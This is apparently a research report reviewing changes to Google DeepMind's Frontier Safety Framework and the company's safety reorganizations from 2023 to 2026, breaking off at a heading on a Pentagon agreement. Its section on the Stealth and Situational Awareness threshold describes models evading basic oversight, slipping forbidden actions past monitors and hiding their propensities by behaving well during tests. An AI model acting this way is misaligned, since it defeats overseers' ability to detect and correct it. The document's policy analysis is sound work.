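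The GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praised TCLs as a way to manage risks before they become severe and recommended that other companies consider something similar. But it found the line between significant and severe CBRN harm unclear. That line determines whether Google must write a safety case, so a vague definition gives the company considerable discretion over whether to write one.

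### Misalignment joins ML R&D

The second entry in the log is the merger of the misalignment and ML R&D domains. The first instrumental reasoning level became the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. A model reaches this level when it can learn enough about its own deployment and evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

The definition is almost the same as in version 3.0, but it now triggers requirements. Google must periodically assess the remaining risk, including risk from high-risk internal uses, and add safeguards such as monitoring if it finds that risk unacceptable.

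Under the "cannot rule out" wording, the laboratory also bears the burden of proof. To place a model below the threshold, testers would have to show that at least one of the two abilities is too weak to meet it. They might check, for example, whether the model can work out how staff monitor it and whether it can get a forbidden action past a simple monitor. The GovAI reviewer called this arguably the most important TCL to get right, but complained that the definition is vague and that outsiders cannot tell which tests would determine whether a model has reached it.

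Google can also accept the risk if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed for significant harm. Version 2.0 called for a safety case that would hold even if the model were trying to undermine human control. The newer approach is easier to defend if many models can evade oversight but hardly any are inclined to, because the older one would impose that requirement on all of them. A weakness of the newer approach is that a model able to evade oversight might also hide its propensities by behaving well during tests.

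Version 3.1 does not replace the second instrumental reasoning level, which covered models that can undermine human control even under monitoring. Removing it weakens the framework, although version 3.0 had attached no requirements to it. The highest thresholds in the merged domain now concern AI research. A model that was very good at deceiving its monitors but did little to speed up AI development would reach only the TCL, and Google would not need to write a safety case for it.

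The two ML R&D CCLs are the same as in version 3.0. For the first, testers would need evidence that using a model had led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". A benchmark alone could not establish this, because testers would have to measure the pace of progress, choose an earlier period for comparison and show that the model, rather than extra computing power or more staff, caused the difference.

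For the second, assessors would have to show that a model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Google DeepMind lets its assessors use internal information about research progress for both, reasoning that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does.

### Security Level 2+

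The third entry raises the recommended security for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs from level 2 to "2+". Google's examples of the added measures include teams devoted to insider threats, identity and background checks for staff with sensitive access, inspection of training data for tampering, simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries, and 24-hour incident response. Levels 3 and 4, which Google recommends for the ML R&D CCLs, now build on 2+.

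This is stronger, and the GovAI reviewer singled it out for praise because companies increasingly see insiders as a serious threat. It also partly answers the objection that a capable thief could steal a model and pass it to less capable attackers. But the review's subtitle is too generous in describing Google as committing to a higher standard. Version 3.1 only recommends level 2+, and Google may accept less if it judges its existing protection adequate, for instance because that protection matches what other developers apply to similar models.

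### The risk process, governance section and glossary

The fourth entry is a more detailed account of risk management, in five steps. Google identifies possible risks and works out how they might occur. It then assesses the inherent risk, meaning the danger a model would pose without safeguards, by testing the model against the CCLs and TCLs. Next it applies safeguards and security, assesses the residual risk, and decides whether to accept it.

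The second step includes a new check that Google calls a material capability change assessment. After further training, staff compare a model with the last fully tested version on features such as size and general benchmark scores, then decide whether it needs full testing again. Rijo described the last three entries in the log as editorial. The GovAI reviewer liked the clearer structure and noted that many of its elements already existed. The five steps do not change the framework's substance, but the new text around them does in several places.

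The fifth entry is a three-sentence governance section. Google DeepMind describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. The section names no council, office or person, so the GovAI reviewer is right to complain that it does not explain who decides or who can block a release. It is neutral compared with version 3.0 but weaker than version 2.0, which was more informative because it named councils.

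The reviewer also had two criticisms about accountability. Google may consult outside experts "as needed" but does not say when, in what role or with what information, and it has not followed Anthropic in promising regular reports on the overall risk from its models. The reviewer tentatively welcomed Google's decision to keep one framework, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had written separate documents to meet their legal duties.

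Vagueness about decisions is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the comparison of twelve companies, found that loose commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether it did what it promised. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median, so Google and its competitors could improve considerably just by copying each other.

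The sixth entry, the glossary, is neutral overall. It defines a frontier model partly by comparison with Google's other models and treats versions that come mainly from the same original training run as one model. The CBRN thresholds depend on the terms significant harm, severe harm and reference scenarios, but the glossary does not define them.

### Changes the log does not mention

A comparison of versions 3.0 and 3.1 shows changes that the log does not list, some of them in footnotes or limited to single words.

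| Change in version 3.1 | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google may skip the full capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as those to a few trusted testers | Weaker | Version 3.0 had no such exemption, though a governance body must find the risk acceptable even if the model has reached a threshold |
| A new version of a model needs full testing only if its added ability could also undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk | Weaker | In version 3.0 a material gain in performance was enough |
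| If a model crosses an alert threshold but is far from the CCL, Google may move the threshold | Weaker | Version 3.0 suggested extra assessments in this situation |
| Safeguard reviews cover "high-risk" instead of "large scale" internal use | Neutral | Small but dangerous uses now count, while large and routine ones may not |
| The conditions for accepting a risk no longer follow the words "for example" | Stronger | The list now looks like a set of requirements |
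| Security must protect weights from tampering as well as theft | Stronger | Version 3.0 dealt mainly with theft |
| Google will review the framework every year, not update it every year | Weaker | It can now complete a review and change nothing |

The first exemption is probably the most important of the weaker changes. It partly reopens the gap for limited releases that version 3.0 had closed. Its condition is reasonable, because reviewers must assume that the model is dangerous and decide whether a small private release would still be acceptable. However, they decide this without the full tests that might reveal how dangerous the model is.

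The company also publicized this version less than the others. The GovAI reviewer wrote that it was the only one without a press release. On the day version 3.1 came out, Google DeepMind did add a short passage about TCLs and the risk process to Flynn and colleagues' post from the previous September, but it does not mention any of the changes in the table.

### From "Google DeepMind" to "Google"

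In a footnote, the GovAI reviewer noted that the document says "Google" rather than "Google DeepMind", and called this a change from earlier versions. The description fits version 3.1, but the change was smaller than the reviewer suggested and dates from September 2025 at the latest, since version 3.0 already used only "Google" in its text.

The two previous versions also rarely used the laboratory's name. Version 1.0 used "Google DeepMind" once in the body of the text, in a passage about existing tests for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. Version 2.0 used it three times, always as part of the title of a council. Both versions otherwise used "we", and both already described the framework as a complement to Google's wider safety practices.

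The laboratory's name therefore disappeared mainly because Google removed the councils from the text. This also removed the text's only evidence of which internal bodies oversaw the framework. It does not show that authority passed from Google DeepMind to its parent company, because the councils may have kept their role without being mentioned. A reorganization between September 2025 and April 2026 cannot have caused the change, which was already in version 3.0.

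### The version in force

Version 3.1 is very probably still in force. It was the latest version on Google DeepMind's list in July 2026 and, according to Rijo, on 23 September. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, also follows version 3.1's pattern of thresholds. The report has both CCL and TCL assessments for CBRN risks and loss of control, but only CCL assessments for cyberattacks and manipulation. Version 3.1 has no domain called "loss of control", so the company's vocabulary may be changing, but there is no sign of a newer version as of 6 December 2026.

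## Company announcements of reorganizations, 2023 to 2025

Google removed the names of its internal councils from the framework in September 2025, so evidence about who ran its safety work must come from other sources. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced most of the large reorganizations in memos to employees, several of which the company published. Journalists and Google DeepMind researchers described other changes. These accounts give fairly reliable dates for the moves of 2023 to 2025, and usually Google's reasons for them.

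### The merger of April 2023

On 20 April 2023, Google merged DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014, with the Brain team from Google Research. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, became head of the combined laboratory. Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *Google DeepMind* that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and help the company build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep up with its competitors. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist, and two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that he would no longer oversee large teams.

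Google kept its responsible AI work out of the merger and in Google Research, which now reported to James Manyika, the senior vice president who later helped announce the new AI Principles. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) called for greater speed and simpler decisions. He also announced a Scientific Board to oversee research, but mentioned no safety team or board.

DeepMind had safety staff before the merger. Rohin Shah, one of the leaders of its AGI safety team, dates that team to 2016 in a recruitment post, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (Shah, 2025). The Responsibility and Safety Council was also several years old by 2023. The merger therefore probably changed little at first for the people who would write the framework. They stayed in the same laboratory, which now also had to build Google's main commercial models.

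### The break-up of the Responsible Innovation team

Another group, the Responsible Innovation team, reviewed projects across Google for compliance with the AI Principles. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reported that the company had recently moved this team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity to centralize governance. The office was part of Global Affairs, Google's policy and lobbying division, so that division had AI reviewers well before Google moved the AI responsibility team there in 2026.

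The reviews took place before launch. According to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a product team could request one, and reviewers then rated the possible harm to people and society. By the end of 2023, the company was reviewing all its generative AI projects. Google carried out more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as the year before, according to its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023).

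In January 2024, Google broke up the team. WIRED reported the change under the headline "Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog". According to *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, a short news digest from Digital Watch, the team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left suddenly and 90% of the staff moved to Trust and Safety. The digest's wording is ambiguous and could mean that Trust and Safety was also part of Global Affairs.

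Google had hinted at such a change in its report on 2023, where it wrote that it was building AI reviews into its general system for managing business risks and working to spread its AI Principles operations "across different functions". Some parts of the company, such as Google Cloud, already had their own specialized review processes. The break-up therefore looks like one step in a longer move away from a single central team, although this does not explain Gennai's sudden departure.

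The Star's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety* (March 2024) reported that Google was cutting fewer than 10 jobs from a trust and safety group of about 250, while asking members of the group to stand by over the weekend to deal with problematic answers from Gemini. The cuts came just as the group was taking on more AI work.

There is no sign that the break-up of the Responsible Innovation team affected the framework. The team judged products against the AI Principles, while Google DeepMind staff were drafting the framework. Some former members of the team may have later joined Trust and Safety's compliance council, which could approve response plans under version 2.0, but Google has not disclosed who sits on the council.

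### A safety organization inside the laboratory

Google DeepMind created an AI Safety and Alignment organization in February 2024 and appointed Anca Dragan, a computer science professor at Berkeley, to lead it. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) presented the organization as a rival to OpenAI's Superalignment division, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than today's.

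This reorganization was the one most closely connected to the Frontier Safety Framework in these years, because the new organization included the people writing it. By August 2024, the organization had three parts, according to members of the safety team in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024). Gemini Safety worked on safety training for current models. Voices of All in Alignment studied how to make AI respect different values and viewpoints. The AGI Safety and Alignment team included the Frontier Safety group.

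Much of the new organization's work had begun before it was formed. The AGI Safety and Alignment team had grown out of two older DeepMind teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. It expanded by 39% in 2023, before Dragan's organization existed, and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. In a comment under the August post, one of its members estimated that its two wings had 30 to 50 people in total, depending on who is counted. Dragan's appointment may have helped the staff finish version 1.0, but they had begun working towards it by 2023.

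Dragan's staff could not publish the framework on their own authority. Shah wrote that quick approval from Hassabis and Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, would not have been enough, because the team had to consult many people across Google. He offered this as evidence that the company took the subject seriously, since those people could otherwise have ignored the proposal. It also means departments outside the laboratory had influence over the text from the beginning. A new manager in one of those departments could have changed a later version even if the drafters and their reporting line stayed the same, and readers would not learn of that from an announcement about Google DeepMind.

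### Responsibility teams move in April 2024

On 18 April 2024, Pichai announced in a memo, which Google published as *Building for our AI future*, that the company would consolidate its model-building teams in Google DeepMind. BNN Bloomberg (2024) described the reorganization as a way to develop AI products faster and more efficiently. In the memo, Pichai also moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", which reversed the previous year's arrangement.

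Pichai also confirmed that other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety. These probably included the Responsible Innovation staff. He argued that the two moves together would make responsibility clearer and improve the exchange of information between people working on models, products and user needs. Google was also standardizing its launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

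The aim of putting staff closer to model builders explains only one of these moves, because the staff who went to Trust and Safety did not join the Gemini developers. Google appears to have wanted some responsibility staff to work beside the people training models and others to work in a company-wide group that tests products.

The Research teams joined Google DeepMind only a month before version 1.0 of the framework came out, and the text of that version shows no sign of their arrival. Responsible AI work at Google had dealt largely with issues such as unfair bias, misinformation and harmful content, none of which became a risk domain in the framework. Some of those who moved may later have belonged to the AI responsibility team and helped apply the framework, but Google's announcements do not describe that team's origins.

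### The laboratory takes over products

Pichai (2024) announced the next large transfer, of product staff, in *The AI opportunity* on 17 October. The team behind the Gemini app would move from Knowledge & Information, the division responsible for Search and advertising, to Google DeepMind under Hassabis. Pichai expected the move to improve feedback, speed up the deployment of new models in the app and make post-training (adjusting a model's behaviour after its main training) more efficient. He did not mention safety staff in the memo.

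Google moved more product teams into Google DeepMind around the turn of 2025. Digital Watch's *AI teams merged into Google's DeepMind for faster progress* reported that the groups responsible for AI Studio and the Gemini API, which outside developers use to build on Google's models, were moving there. Google DeepMind had taken on Google's main AI app and its developer tools in less than two years.

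The people who wrote the framework stayed in place during these transfers, but the organization around them changed. Gemini Safety and the managers of the Gemini app now answered to the same chief executive. That could help the safety staff get changes into the product, but it also gave the chief executive more reason to care about launch dates.

Version 2.0 followed in February 2025, but its main additions were already planned before the Gemini app team arrived.

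In April 2025, Google put Josh Woodward, the head of its experimental products group, in charge of Gemini. In June, Pichai created the job of chief AI architect and gave it to Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer. Kavukcuoglu kept that position and became a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai. *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Pichai wanted him to bring models into products with "more seamless integration, faster iteration, and greater efficiency".

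Kavukcuoglu's promotion gave a senior manager of the laboratory a direct line to Google's chief executive for product development, but it did not transfer a team. Version 3.0 of the framework appeared three months later. The safety team had planned to do more about ML R&D since at least February, before the promotion, although Kavukcuoglu or others could still have influenced how it carried out the plan.

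### Safety staff in 2025

Changes within the safety teams in 2025 are harder to date. In February 2025, the AGI Safety and Alignment team had the same five leaders as in August 2024 and described the same basic division into alignment research and Frontier Safety. *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind* (July 2026), a recruitment post, described many of the basic facts about working on the team as "mostly unchanged" since 2025. The team was still part of Google DeepMind.

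Google DeepMind's internal structure became more detailed at some point. An undated outside directory, Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, lists a Frontier Safety Risk Assessment group that handles tests, threat models and the framework. It also lists separate groups for mitigations and for "Loss of Control", which covers ways to keep control of misaligned models. The name "Loss of Control" matches a risk heading in the October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon. Without a date for the new groups, it is impossible to tell whether the laboratory reorganized its staff to fit its risk categories or named the categories after the groups that worked on them.

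The kind of work also shifted. In an interview with the podcaster Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah said that over the previous year or two his team had come to need people who could implement known safety measures more than people who could devise new ones. A company announcement would be unlikely to record this gradual change in priorities and hiring.

### Closeness and independence

Google argues that moving responsibility staff into the laboratory gives them influence earlier. Staff who work beside a model's developers can affect how they train it, while outsiders can filter its answers or try to delay its release once it is finished. Google says its policy is to consider safety "from the earliest research stages", and its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) calls its approach "fully embedded" in research and product development.

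Shah gave a practical reason to take this argument seriously. Google has to produce a single set of weights for Gemini that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, including safety, speed and support for many languages, and a change made for safety can unexpectedly damage something else. Anyone proposing such a change therefore has to know a lot about the rest of the model and persuade its developers that the change will not cause problems, which should be easier from inside the laboratory.

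Distance can also make testing worse. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), an interview study of AI ethics staff not specific to Google, describes product teams that did not give ethics workers access to a system matching the one customers used. Four interviewees also described product teams making ethical decisions without consulting the ethics team.

Critics worry that staff inside a product organization will answer to managers whose success depends on launches. A Bloomberg investigation, carried by Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), cited 18 current and former workers in reporting that Google gave ethics less priority as it hurried to release Bard, its first AI chatbot. In its summary of the investigation, 9to5Google wrote that Google had told its ethics teams "not to get in the way". A spokesperson replied that Google was continuing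 to invest in the teams that applied its AI Principles.

The best research on this subject supports the critics, although it is not about Google DeepMind. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. One of its four authors worked at Google Research. The participants found most product teams friendly, but had trouble getting attention for problems that might delay a launch. Their companies rewarded measurable results, and the benefits of preventing harm are difficult to measure. The sample was small, and many people contacted declined to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements. The study is therefore better evidence that these pressures exist than of how common they are.

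In his memos, Pichai justified nearly every move on grounds of speed or efficiency, including those that also had a safety rationale. When Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory in 2026, he said its mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, but named the Gemini roadmap as his primary focus, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

Keeping reviewers outside product teams is not enough to protect them, however. When Google released Bard in March 2023, Gennai's team was in the compliance office. Gennai reportedly overruled a risk evaluation that had found Bard unready, though she said the decision was not hers alone. If the report is accurate, a separate reporting line helped little because senior staff could overrule the reviewers' findings. The power to block a release, and protection for people who use it, probably matter more than which division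 employs the reviewers.

What the staff do also matters. Those who design tests or train a model to refuse dangerous requests benefit a lot from working with its developers, but those who decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable need more independence, because rejecting a model can block their colleagues' launch. If the reorganizations weakened the framework, the effects would probably appear more in its rules on approval and exemptions than in its lists of dangerous abilities. Some changes in versions 3.0 and 3.1 do loosen those rules, but people other than product managers might also have wanted that. Shah told Wiblin that he opposed firm commitments because researchers often change their minds about which measures are best, and that the safety community overemphasizes tests before deployment.

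Frequent reorganization may do harm wherever staff end up. Ali and colleagues found that it cut ethics workers off from the knowledge and relationships they needed to get things done. A reviewer who knows which engineer to call may lose that advantage after a transfer, even one meant to bring the two groups closer. Google may also move safety staff for reasons largely unrelated to safety. An unnamed engineer said in Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) that when something underperforms, Google's usual solution is "a huge reorg".

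### Missing headcounts and powers

The announcements are good evidence of when teams moved and whose organization they joined, but much weaker evidence of how large the teams were. Pichai did not disclose how many responsibility staff went to Google DeepMind or to Trust and Safety in 2024, or how many stayed in their jobs afterwards. In his April memo he named the executives in charge of Google Research and the new hardware division, but nobody in charge of the responsibility teams. The few figures come from safety researchers and journalists who counted different groups at different times, so the figures cannot show whether Google's total safety staff grew or shrank.

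The memos also don't specify who can stop a release. In 2024 Pichai promised "clearer responsibility and accountability", which could mean that a safety manager gained a veto, or only that a product manager became answerable for the result. Shah said in his interview that the laboratory tests for present-day harms, such as helping someone write a suicide note, before every launch, and that if the results are bad enough, "we won't launch that model". But he was describing ordinary product safety tests, and he did not identify who sets that threshold.

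## Bylines and titles: who led AGI safety work

Pichai named almost nobody from the safety side in his memos, but signatures, job titles and the researchers' own posts are enough to reconstruct much of the leadership. Six senior people come up most often. Anca Dragan heads the AI Safety and Alignment organization, and Rohin Shah leads its AGI Safety and Alignment team. Allan Dafoe works on governance, Helen King on responsibility and Four Flynn on security. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council.

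### Who signed the announcements

Google DeepMind announced versions 1.0 and 3.0 in blog posts with bylines. The post for version 2.0 has no byline but ends with a long list of credits. Version 3.1 had only an unsigned note added to the version 3.0 post. The latest comparable post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), is about a new model, not a new version of the framework.

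| Announcement | Date | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Anca Dragan, Helen King, Allan Dafoe |
| Version 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Nobody, but the closing credits name 47 people |
| Version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Four Flynn, Helen King, Anca Dragan |
| Version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Nobody |
| Gemini 4 Argon safety post | 13 October 2026 | Anca Dragan, Raluca Ada Popa |

Flynn appears in the 2025 byline where Dafoe had been in 2024, but Google DeepMind listed both among the nine people who led the work on version 2.0, along with Dragan and King. It also listed five people who developed that version and 33 who contributed to it. Since Dafoe and Flynn were both leaders, it is doubtful that security had gained influence at the expense of governance.

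None of these four signatories is among the five developers. Shah is one of the five, but he has not signed a framework announcement. Neither has Hassabis, another of the nine leaders, who ran the whole laboratory. The bylines seem to identify senior people who would answer for the framework in public. They are weak evidence of who drafted it, and even weaker evidence of who could have refused to approve it.

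A name's absence from a byline is even weaker evidence of a person's role than its presence. Dafoe did not sign *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), an April post whose signatories included Flynn and Legg. But Shallow Review's directory lists 30 authors for *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the laboratory's main paper on the subject that year, and Dafoe is among them.

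The credits are better evidence than a byline, although Google DeepMind did not specify who wrote which passage or who settled disagreements. The credits include people from well outside the research teams, such as Kent Walker, then Google's president of global affairs. His division therefore had some part in the framework 19 months before it took over the AI responsibility team, though Google has not described a formal role for it. The posts for versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no such credits, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether the same people drafted those versions.

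### A small team in 2024

Dafoe once led DeepMind's Long-term Strategy and Governance Team, according to *Allan Dafoe*, an undated profile from CSER, a Cambridge research centre. By July 2024 he was Director of Frontier Safety and Governance. In a biography from that month in *Select Recorded Talks*, he wrote that he oversaw work on dangerous capability evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation protocols. Those tasks make up most of the framework, so his job was probably among the closest to it at the laboratory.

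He led the AGI Safety and Alignment team with Dragan, Shah and Dave Orr. Stanford Law School's *David Orr* gives Orr's title as Director of Engineering for AI Safety and Alignment. Legg was the team's executive sponsor, usually a senior manager who supports a team among other executives but doesn't run it day to day.

In their August 2024 summary, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Seb Farquhar and Dragan claimed a leading part in the framework for their team, writing that "our small team led the Google-wide strategy" on matching safeguards to dangerous abilities. They thought Google's situation was harder than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because Google used its models in many products, each with its own staff to consult and safeguards to plan. They also described the framework as applying to Google. Although the laboratory's name stayed in the text for another year, the people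 working on the framework had never thought of it as a policy for the laboratory alone.

The summary also shows that matching safeguards to CCLs was already one of the team's priorities six months before version 2.0, which introduced new security levels. Flynn, a security specialist who had not signed the first announcement, helped lead that version. He may have influenced which levels Google chose, but his involvement is not needed to explain the plan to choose them.

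### Changes of title in 2025

Dafoe's title had changed by November 2025, when GovAI, which he founded, listed him as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance, a title that no longer included the word "safety". However, a separate GovAI page, *Allan Dafoe*, still gave the older title in May 2026, as did Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* in August. The newer title is more likely to be right, because institutions often leave old titles on their websites but have little reason to invent a more senior one.

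If Dafoe stopped overseeing tests and safeguards when he took the new title, then the supervisor of the framework's central subject changed at roughly the time of version 3.0. He may equally have taken on a wider job that included his old duties. Version 3.0 did make one change in his field, removing the names of the councils that approved response plans. There is no evidence that this change is connected to his new title, and it is not known which came first.

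Legg's connection to the framework also became harder to see, because his AGI Safety Council was among the bodies no longer named. The credits for version 2.0 had listed him only as a contributor.

Shah's position, by contrast, became clearer. Wiblin introduced him in the December 2025 interview as head of AGI Safety and Alignment. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) described the team as "led by Rohin Shah" and mentioned neither a wider leadership group nor an executive sponsor. Shah may have taken over from the group of four, or the short recruitment post may simply have named the person in daily charge.

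His long tenure matters because some of the framework's looser passages fit his opposition to firm commitments. He gave Wiblin an example of how a commitment can go wrong. Two or three years earlier, many researchers wanted to add more alignment papers to training data so that models could help with the research. Now many would rather filter those papers out, because a model might imitate the malicious AI they describe or learn how to evade planned safeguards. A company that had committed to the old advice would be doing something many researchers now think is harmful.

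This is a good argument against committing to a technique, but a less convincing one against committing to a result, because a company could promise not to release a model above a certain level of risk and still choose how to reduce that risk. The argument does mean, though, that looser wording could have come from people who had worked on the framework for years. It is unknown whether Shah wrote or supported any particular passage in version 3.0.

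### Departures to Anthropic

At least two senior people with safety or security expertise left for Anthropic. One was Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI models and announced his move in March 2025, a month after version 2.0 came out. Willison (2025), in *Career Update*, attributed the move partly to Carlini's frustration with how hard it was to publish research at Google DeepMind after the 2023 merger with Google Brain. Carlini is not among the 47 people credited in version 2.0, and his complaint was about publishing, not the framework. Still, the complaint suggests that the merger changed working conditions even for researchers who stayed in the same laboratory.

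Orr's departure is more relevant, because he was one of the four people running the team that worked on the framework. In an undated forum profile, he describes himself as Anthropic's Safeguards lead and mentions his earlier safety work at Google DeepMind. He was still among the team's leaders in February 2025, so he must have left later. His name does not appear in the version 2.0 credits either. He could have influenced the framework as a manager, but there is no evidence that he drafted it. Without a departure date, nobody can tell which revisions came after he left.

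Carlini and Orr are probably not the only ones, because many researchers change jobs without a public explanation. Alex Turner, a co-author of the 2025 paper on AGI safety, resigned in 2026. None of the five people credited with developing version 2.0 is known to have left before version 3.1 appeared, although there is little evidence about three of them.

### Framework work spreads across Google

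The gradual spread of the work to more teams may have mattered more than any departure. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that much of the relevant work took place within the AGI Safety and Alignment team when version 1.0 came out, but that by July 2026 it was being done by "a huge number of teams across Google".

Shah and Farquhar's description of risk assessments gives some idea of how the groups divide the work. The AGI Safety and Alignment team tests whether models can evade oversight and understand their own situation, and it studies how well people can follow a model's written reasoning. Partner teams developed the tests for manipulation and cyberattacks. The AGI team also helps develop safeguards, which Shah and Farquhar called a less central part of its work.

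Version 3.0, which added manipulation to the risks it covered, therefore probably had input from more people than version 1.0. A wider group could bring in specialist knowledge, but also more managers who wanted flexible rules. Shah and Farquhar did not say when the expansion happened, so it cannot be matched to a particular revision.

They called version 2.0 a substantial strengthening of the framework but described versions 3.0 and 3.1 only by their main additions. They also believed that the framework had prompted Google to start developing safeguards well before it needed them. Their example was probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Installing probes had meant changing many parts of the system that runs Gemini, so an early start was useful. This is a favourable account by people with a stake in the framework, and it mentions none of the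 changes that weakened it.

The team's formal role appears to be advisory. Google wrote in *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), a job notice from 23 July, that the team advises executive leadership on AI risks through the framework, using its own threat models and evaluations. An adviser can have great influence, especially on a technical subject, but the executives still decide. Shah's continued presence is therefore good evidence that the expertise behind the framework was stable, but much weaker evidence about the executives' decisions.

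### Programme management within post-training

In early 2026 Google DeepMind advertised for a *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety* to coordinate its safety work, with applications due by 6 March. The job was in the programme management team for "Post-Training & Alignment". The new manager would oversee the delivery of safety training data, prepare reviews for executives and manage other programme managers. The portfolio ranged from Gemini development to long-term AGI safety research.

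The notice is not evidence that Google had just put its safety researchers under the people who prepare Gemini for release, even though Version 3.1 came out about six weeks after the deadline. Programme managers mainly coordinate schedules and remove obstacles, and the company wanted someone who could persuade other teams "without relying on direct authority". In another 2026 notice, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, Google DeepMind described a job in Gemini Safety that involved working with both the AGI Safety team and the Gemini post-training organization. The three groups were evidently still distinct, even if they shared some project management.

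Sharing it could still affect which research gets done. A programme manager responsible for on-time delivery has a reason to prefer work that can go into the next Gemini model, but can also help safety staff get a change adopted.

Shah and Farquhar wrote that the AGI Safety and Alignment team used to avoid working on Gemini's current priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team changed its approach because it now thinks today's models are probably similar to the ones that will substantially speed up AI research. If so, making current models safer should also help with those later ones. The team's move towards Gemini therefore does not show that product managers had taken control of it.

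### Where the leaders stood in late 2026

Public evidence confirms Dragan's position in October 2026 and Shah's in July. Their profiles on the website of FAR.AI, a research organization, match the laboratory's own posts about their roles. The evidence for the other four is older or less certain.

| Person | Known roles | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | Head of AI Safety and Alignment since February 2024 | Signed the Gemini 4 Argon post in October 2026 |
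| Rohin Shah | One of the AGI Safety and Alignment team's leaders in August 2024; its head by December 2025 | Still led the team in July 2026 |
| Allan Dafoe | Director of Frontier Safety and Governance in July 2024; probably Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance by November 2025 | An outside profile still placed him at the laboratory in August 2026 |
| Helen King | Senior director of responsibility in February 2025 | Signed the version 3.0 post in September 2025; later position unclear |
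| Four Flynn | One of the leaders of version 2.0 in February 2025 | Signed the version 3.0 post in September 2025; later position unclear |
| Shane Legg | Executive sponsor of the AGI Safety and Alignment team in 2024 and early 2025; led the AGI Safety Council | Signed a post on AGI safety in April 2025; later role in safety work unclear |

King's position is the most important unknown, because Google moved the AI responsibility team to Global Affairs in September 2026. Blueprint for Free Speech did not name the team's leader in its account of the transfer. King may have moved with the team, stayed at the laboratory or already left her post. Her name is not on the Argon post a month later, but that post was about one model, and she had not signed every earlier safety post.

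Popa, who did sign the Argon post, works at both Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, as Dragan does. Her exact title at the laboratory is unclear, but her work includes preventing people from using Gemini for cyberattacks, the subject of her May 2026 conference talk, *Securing Gemini from Cyberattack Misuse*. She also co-wrote the 2025 AGI safety paper, so she had worked with the laboratory's safety researchers for at least a year before the Argon post. She probably signed the post because of its subject, and there is no sign that she had replaced King or Flynn.

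The leadership was quite stable across the four versions. Dragan headed the safety organization when each came out, and nobody is known to have replaced the leaders of responsibility or security during that time. Hassabis ran the laboratory throughout, and Axios reported that he stepped aside in August 2026. The known exceptions are Dafoe's new title and Orr's departure, either of which could have come before or after version 3.0.

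## Leaked documents and staff accounts: the changes of 2026

The senior people behind the framework changed little between 2024 and April 2026. In the five months after version 3.1 appeared, Google signed a military agreement that hundreds of its staff opposed, replaced the head of the laboratory, and moved about 90 people who test models for severe risks into its policy and lobbying division. Google published memos about the new head, but most of what outsiders know about the military agreement and the staff move comes from leaks, anonymous interviews and the writing of a researcher who resigned.

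### The Pentagon agreement

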